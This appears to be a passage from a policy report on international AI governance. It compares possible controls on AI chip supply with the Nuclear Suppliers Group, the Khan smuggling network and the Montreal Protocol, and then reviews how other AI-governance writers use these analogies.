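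Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He might not consider an arrangement between two governments globalist, and he has already accepted the incident channel. But every rule in the table needs American consent, and for the next two years that consent would have to come from Trump.

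Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. China could help bring these countries into an agreement if it joined. If it stayed out, it could offer them Huawei chips and data centres that no American supplier could cut off, though it would have few chips to spare for several years.

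## Earlier agreements that relied on a few suppliers

Governments have tried at least twice before to restrict many countries by controlling sales from a few. In the 1970s the main nuclear exporters agreed on common conditions of sale. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol limited production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Both efforts achieved a good deal, but in neither case was it enough that there were few suppliers.

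### The nuclear exporters

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold it, which used heavy water from the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 provided for safeguards on nuclear exports, in the form of accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the treaty did little to discourage exporters from selling the means to make bomb material, and neither India nor France, a major exporter, had signed it.

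The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, then secretary of state, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries over a large public conference, probably because the meeting would be easier to manage. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany became the founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in London in April 1975.

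These countries were competing to sell reactors, so a country that insisted on strict safeguards could lose an order to one that didn't. The seven governments could agree to stop undercutting one another on safeguards, and no buyer could veto the agreement. This case is close to the strong version of the supplier argument.

Each supplier had a veto, however. France feared looking like part of a cartel, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. Kissinger therefore promised that the group would decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone. Canada wanted buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, but France refused, so the group required safeguards only on what its members sold. Agreement was possible because only seven governments took part, but the most reluctant of them largely set the terms.

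Fifteen governments had adopted the guidelines by January 1978, when they sent them to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), usually known as INFCIRC/254, contains the full text. A buyer had to promise not to make a nuclear explosive. It also had to protect the material from theft, accept IAEA safeguards and obtain similar promises from anyone it resold to. A country that bought an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the uranium isotope needed for fuel or bombs, had to agree not to enrich beyond 20% without the seller's consent.

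The guidelines also covered buyers that might learn to supply themselves. If a country bought an enrichment plant and started up another of the same type within 20 years, the suppliers would presume it had used the technology they sold, and safeguards would apply to the second plant too. Scher and colleagues worry similarly about a country that builds up a chip industry as a member and then leaves.

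The guidelines had no legal force, and Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA that they still lacked the laws to carry out the part on technology. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. It resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear program had got. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, in 1992 members added controls on dual-use goods, such as machine tools and lasers. They also began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, which Canada had asked for 17 years earlier.

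It is hard to say how much the group slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Pakistan did not get the French plants they wanted for extracting plutonium from used fuel, but American pressure on each deal probably mattered more than the guidelines. Sastry and colleagues give some credit to nuclear controls as a whole, citing the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of any nuclear terrorism. A senior American official who helped set up the group thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

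The physicist R. Scott Kemp thinks this exception has become the rule. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he studied gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that most enrichment programs use. Kemp concludes from the history of twenty countries that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. MIT News reports his finding that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs. He wants governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

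### The Khan network

Centrifuge technology once had very few suppliers. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, was the only commercial centrifuge enterprise when it started in 1971. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan then bought parts abroad. The suppliers' list left out dual-use equipment, and in 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, which centrifuges need to run.

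Khan later sold the technology to other countries, including Libya. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs the Libyan program from documents, interviews and equipment. Libya turned down Khan's first offer in 1984 because it thought its industry couldn't do the work. It bought centrifuge designs around 1990 and received 20 assembled machines, with parts for 200 more, in 1997. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 machines of a better type, then raised the order to 10,000. According to Dawn, each machine had roughly 100 components, so the order required about a million parts.

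Khan's network arranged for companies and workshops in 13 countries to make and ship the equipment. Dawn reports that workshops sent parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them for Libya. Four of the 13 countries (Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland) had adopted the suppliers' guidelines in 1978. The network therefore worked partly inside the group's member countries, by ordering parts whose purpose was hard to recognize individually. When Italy seized a shipment in October 2003, another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship went unnoticed, according to the Arms Control Association.

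Yet Libya never enriched any uranium. A foreign expert spent about a decade there without producing a working centrifuge, and the rotating parts for the 10,000 machines never arrived. Libya is hard to reconcile with Kemp's argument, because it had money, designs and foreign help but still lacked the skills. Controls on suppliers seem to have worked best against countries with weak industries.

AI chips should be harder to copy than centrifuges, because a network of small workshops couldn't make high-bandwidth memory or print a 5 nm die. But smugglers don't need to make chips, because they can buy them through a front company. A trained model may be a closer parallel to Khan's designs. The IAEA was disturbed to find that much of the Khan network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easy to pass on. Sastry and colleagues point out that nuclear designs have often not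 been enough to build a bomb, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training.

### What the treaty added

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no inspectors. It made IAEA safeguards a condition of sale, so it could work only because the IAEA already existed. Some countries that had refused to join the NPT therefore had to accept inspections of whatever they bought. Until 1992, however, they could still run other nuclear plants without inspections.

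Under the NPT, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors check all their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian technology. The suppliers could not secure these commitments themselves, but their group supported the treaty by making it harder for countries to get the same technology without making the promise. This is good evidence that chip suppliers could strengthen an AI agreement, but weak evidence that they could replace one.

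### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. In the mid-1980s, roughly twenty companies made most of the CFCs outside the communist countries. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted. By the time it came into force in January 1989, 29 countries and the Community had joined, with about four-fifths of consumption. By 2009 it had 196 parties, including every member of the United Nations. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI laboratory, cites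 it as the first UN treaty that every country ratified.

The parties first agreed to halve their production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. Nobody had to count spray cans, because the Protocol defined a country's consumption by a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments could calculate this from the records of a few factories and customs offices, much like the calculation for missing chips. Being able to do so is the clearest benefit of having few producers.

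The Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect, and they prepared to restrict products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Under the 1987 text, members would no longer be able to subtract exports to non-members from their consumption figures from 1993. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member would have been counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 70, so it would have had to use less at home. In 1990 the parties agreed to ban such exports altogether. A chip agreement could use the earlier rule and count sales to outsiders against the seller's own allowance, which suppliers might accept more easily than a ban.

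These rules put pressure on countries that bought CFCs or exported goods containing them. They had less effect on China and India, which could make CFCs themselves and expected their people to buy many more refrigerators. The Protocol already let countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still objected to the cost of switching. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay for the switch, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

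Substitutes mattered at least as much as money. Chemical companies were developing replacements for most uses, and the large CFC producers were well placed to sell them. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The parties could then tighten the limits quickly, and richer countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. Some of the replacements, the HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those too.

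Some factories cheated even though every country had joined the agreement. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists later traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect this cheating by measuring the air far from any factory, but they could not detect a secret AI training run this way.

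Governments could measure CFCs and credibly threaten a trade ban because only a few producers made them. The small number of producers does not explain why China and India joined or why the producers stopped resisting.

### How AI chips compare

| | Nuclear exports | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Seven governments at first, fifteen by 1978 | Roughly twenty main companies | One to three firms at the narrowest steps |
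| Substitutes | Domestic plants and black-market parts | Chemicals that did the same job with less harm to the ozone layer | Chinese chips and more efficient training |
| Useful life | Decades for an enrichment plant | Seconds for a spray can, years for a refrigerator | Typically three to six years |
| Gain from staying out | Freedom to build a bomb | Lower costs for a while, but lost trade | A chance to catch up while members hold back |

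AI chips have few suppliers, even compared with the dual-use nuclear products in the Leverhulme figures cited earlier. But the nuclear exporters had trouble with France because of the number of governments involved, and a limit on chip production would need nearly as many governments as the seven that met in London.

**Substitutes** helped the Montreal Protocol but weakened the nuclear controls. CFC substitutes gave buyers what they wanted without the harm, whereas a home-built centrifuge gave a government the capability that suppliers were trying to keep from it. A Huawei chip outside the agreement would do the same, as would a method for training a forbidden model on fewer chips. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be rented computing in a monitored data centre, which could satisfy a hospital or a university but probably not a government that wants AI no foreigner can switch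 off.

A supplier has more power over customers who must keep buying. Owners of old refrigerators needed CFC refills, and reactors need new fuel every year or two, but an enrichment plant can run for decades. Judged only by how long they last, chips are closer to refrigerants and reactor fuel than to enrichment plants. But better training methods keep making old chips more useful, whereas stored uranium and CFCs did not become more potent.

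**Gains from staying out** are the biggest difference between an AI agreement and the Montreal Protocol. A country that kept using CFCs gained no power over its neighbours, and the trade rules cancelled much of its savings. A country that stays out of an AI agreement could gain a military or economic lead. In this respect AI is much more like nuclear weapons. Most states chose to go without them, but India, Pakistan and North Korea made large sacrifices to get them. A chip agreement will therefore probably face a few determined holdouts even if it offers everyone else good terms.

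### What writers on AI governance make of the comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" come with warnings about the differences. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, and governments disagree about the danger. She still defends the comparison, partly because it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

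*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the analogy furthest, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It argues that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of bomb material affects a weapon's yield. The falling computing needs described earlier weaken this argument.

Sastry and colleagues call the analogy encouraging but imperfect. They compare a chip to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, because it processes the data that passes through it. This supports looking at useful life, since a centrifuge keeps working after the supplier leaves. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium, which inspectors can identify by its radiation at a border or in a sample. Hatz cites a more hopeful analysis by Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable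 if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

The political lessons are less encouraging for supplier states. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports Boudreaux's view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In Boudreaux's account, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If that is right, China would reject a chip agreement designed to preserve an American lead, however few suppliers there were. Hatz also notes the objection that a "club" of advanced states would deepen global inequality, which is close to what France feared in 1975.

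*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses controls on uranium enrichment as a model for chip registries, but acknowledges that these controls did not stop North Korea. One such failure could defeat the purpose of a treaty that bans dangerous training everywhere, though a looser agreement could survive it, as the NPT has.

Writers on AI say less about the Montreal Protocol. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to scientific agreement about the danger, alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries. It doesn't give the number of producers as a cause. It warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. Governments could copy the financial help fairly easily, for example by paying for shared computing, but they can't simply buy scientific agreement or alternative technologies.

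Another difference is the time available to build and repair controls. Ansari notes that nuclear controls took decades to build, and that Belfield expects similar institutions for AI to take "years or decades". The nuclear exporters stopped meeting for more than a decade and still had time to repair their rules after Iraq exposed the gaps. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, it would fall almost 60,000-fold during a ten-year pause.
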